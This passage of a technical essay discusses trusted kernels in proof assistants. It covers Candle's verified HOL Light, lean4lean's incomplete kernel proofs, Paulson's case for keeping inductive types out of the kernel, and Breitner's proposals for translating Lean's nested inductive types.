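The third link addresses the weakness of HOL Light that Wenzel pointed out. CakeML has no feature for relabelling a value's type, and the proof covers hostile programs as well as careless ones. The parser for the user's commands is part of the program, so a fault in it could make Candle run something other than what the user typed. Such a fault couldn't make Candle export a false theorem, though, because the result covers all possible commands.

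Any program can print the characters "⊢ 0 = 1" on the screen, and no theorem about a kernel can prevent that. Candle therefore exports theorems through a separate output channel, and its guarantee applies to what comes out there. Someone who reads only the screen still can't tell whether a printed theorem was proved.

The result still assumes a set theory strong enough to interpret HOL, for the same reason that Harrison needed his axiom I. The proof was checked in HOL4, so a reader has to trust that HOL4 checked this one proof correctly. The processor has to behave as the formal model describes, and the operating system has to pass the output on unchanged. Like mm0-c's planned theorem, the result allows the program to stop early, for instance when it runs out of memory. The reader also has to understand the exported statement and all the definitions it depends on.

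People disagree about how seriously to take hardware faults. Kubota quotes Paulson's report that many mathematicians consider computers too uncertain to rely on, because cosmic rays can flip bits in memory. Kubota is unconvinced, since physical effects also disturb human brains. He has a good case for random faults, because a second run on another machine will almost never fail in the same place. That reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who can cause faults deliberately, and none of the theorems above covers such an attack.

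### How far lean4lean has got

Lean has nothing comparable to Candle yet. Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2014 as a C++ program. In 2019, Carneiro described its type theory and argued for its consistency on paper. Lean 4 moved everything except the kernel into Lean itself, and lean4lean added a kernel written in Lean in 2024. The later stages of the plan are to formalize the type theory, prove that the kernel follows it, and formally prove consistency. The proof about the kernel is so far incomplete. Candle has the equivalent of all these stages for a much simpler logic, and it also has a verified compiler.

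Lean's developers also count Carneiro's checker as an independent kernel. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists it beside the C++ kernel, nanoda and a Rust checker called nanobruijn, and argues that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But Carneiro also uses the checker for proofs, which apply to the official kernel only if the checker is a copy of it. In *kernel extension*, a 2024 discussion on Lean's forum (Breitner, 2024), he asked to be told of every kernel change because he maintains "a carbon copy of the C++ code in lean" and wants to keep it that way. Until the proofs are finished, a copy is the worst choice for catching the official kernel's bugs, as the missing check for phantom parameters showed in July.

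In the same discussion, Arthur Adjedj, who had been experimenting with the kernel, pointed out that it never type-checked recursors. Breitner agreed that a check would do no harm and should add little overhead. Carneiro said that proving the recursors correct was on lean4lean's agenda, though it might take a while. The developers added the check nearly two years later, in response to the attacks of August 2026.

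### Why so much is in the kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 essay on the Collatz affair on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson asks why the machinery for inductive types and recursive functions is in the kernel. He blames the preference for proof objects. Only systems that store proof objects seem to need all this machinery in the trusted part, while the HOL systems build both inductive types and recursive functions from a few simple axioms.

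A recursive function shows the difference. In HOL, a user who wants the factorial function asks a package for it, and the package first proves

⊢ ∃f. f(0) = 1 ∧ ∀n. f(n+1) = (n+1)·f(n).

Once the package has proved that a function f exists, a kernel rule lets it name f. A request for a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1 fails because the package cannot prove that such a function exists. HOL therefore needs no guard checker in its kernel, and the bugs that Stérin's agents found in Rocq's guard checker would have been ordinary package bugs in HOL.

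Types work in a similar way. To make a type of trees, the package describes trees as certain objects of an existing type and proves that at least one such object exists. The kernel then adds a new type that matches those objects one for one. The package also has to prove induction and recursion over trees as theorems. If the package handled a nested type wrongly, as Lean's kernel did, one of these proofs would fail.

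This is the minimal-language rule, and Paulson is clearly right about the July bug. The rule explains less about August's faults, because a package could not take over a cache of equalities or a reference counter.

The usual objection to moving constructions out of the kernel is that it makes the system slower and less convenient. Lean and Rocq kernels run recursive functions directly, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of a computation with calls to the kernel. Speed matters less, since most mathematics needs little computation. Convenience is harder to give up in a type theory. Lean has types such as "lists of length n", and it treats lists of length 2 + 2 and lists of length 4 as the same type because the kernel can compute 2 + 2. If the rules for addition were only theorems, users would have to insert a conversion wherever they used one type in place of the other. HOL's types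 can't depend on numbers in this way, so HOL users don't have this problem.

Another reply is that limiting a kernel to a few basic inductive types, such as numbers and pairs, may not simplify it much. Such a kernel already needs most of the theory behind the general version, so it may as well offer that. This is a fair defence of plain inductive types, but it doesn't cover nested ones, which the kernel has to rewrite before it can check them.

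### Breitner's translations

In July 2024, two years before the bug, Breitner proposed taking nested types out of Lean's kernel. Lean's front end would take over writing out a special list type for trees, here called ListTree, and then have the kernel replace it with the ordinary List of Trees. The kernel would only check that the types, constructors and recursors agree, that the rules of computation still hold, and that no definition ends up depending on itself.

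Carneiro would "love to see nested inductives removed from the kernel", but he distrusted the replacement step because adding new computation rules to existing types affects every other computation, and the wrong rule could make the kernel run for ever. He wanted a precise description of the change and ideally a proof that it was sound.

Adjedj believed that Lean 3 had also translated nested types outside its kernel, and that the developers gave this up mainly because of performance. Carneiro remembered the Lean 3 version as "both buggy and incomplete". Breitner pointed out that one known slowdown, in how the simplifier looked up its rules, should no longer occur in Lean 4. Carneiro then showed that the translation can go further by merging the two types Tree and ListTree into one, with a tag marking which of the two a value belongs to. The kernel then wouldn't need types that refer to each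 other either.

In October 2024, when Adjedj had a version of the kernel that accepted still more kinds of nested type, Breitner found its complexity "a bit scary". He wrote that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list. Adjedj agreed. The bug of July 2026 was in a neighboring step, which turns nested types into mutual ones and back.

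Breitner has since begun a tool called lean-inductive-models, which leaves Lean's kernel and its users' files unchanged. After Lean has accepted a declaration, a translator rewrites it using simpler types, and a separate kernel for a simpler type theory can check the result. The translator needn't be trusted to get the proofs right, because the second kernel would reject a bad one, but someone must still check that the translated theorem means the same as the original. The simpler theory is also a more realistic target for verification than all of Lean, since nested inductive types are among the last parts that lean4lean has yet to formalize. So far the tool does only part of this translation, and only for inductive types.
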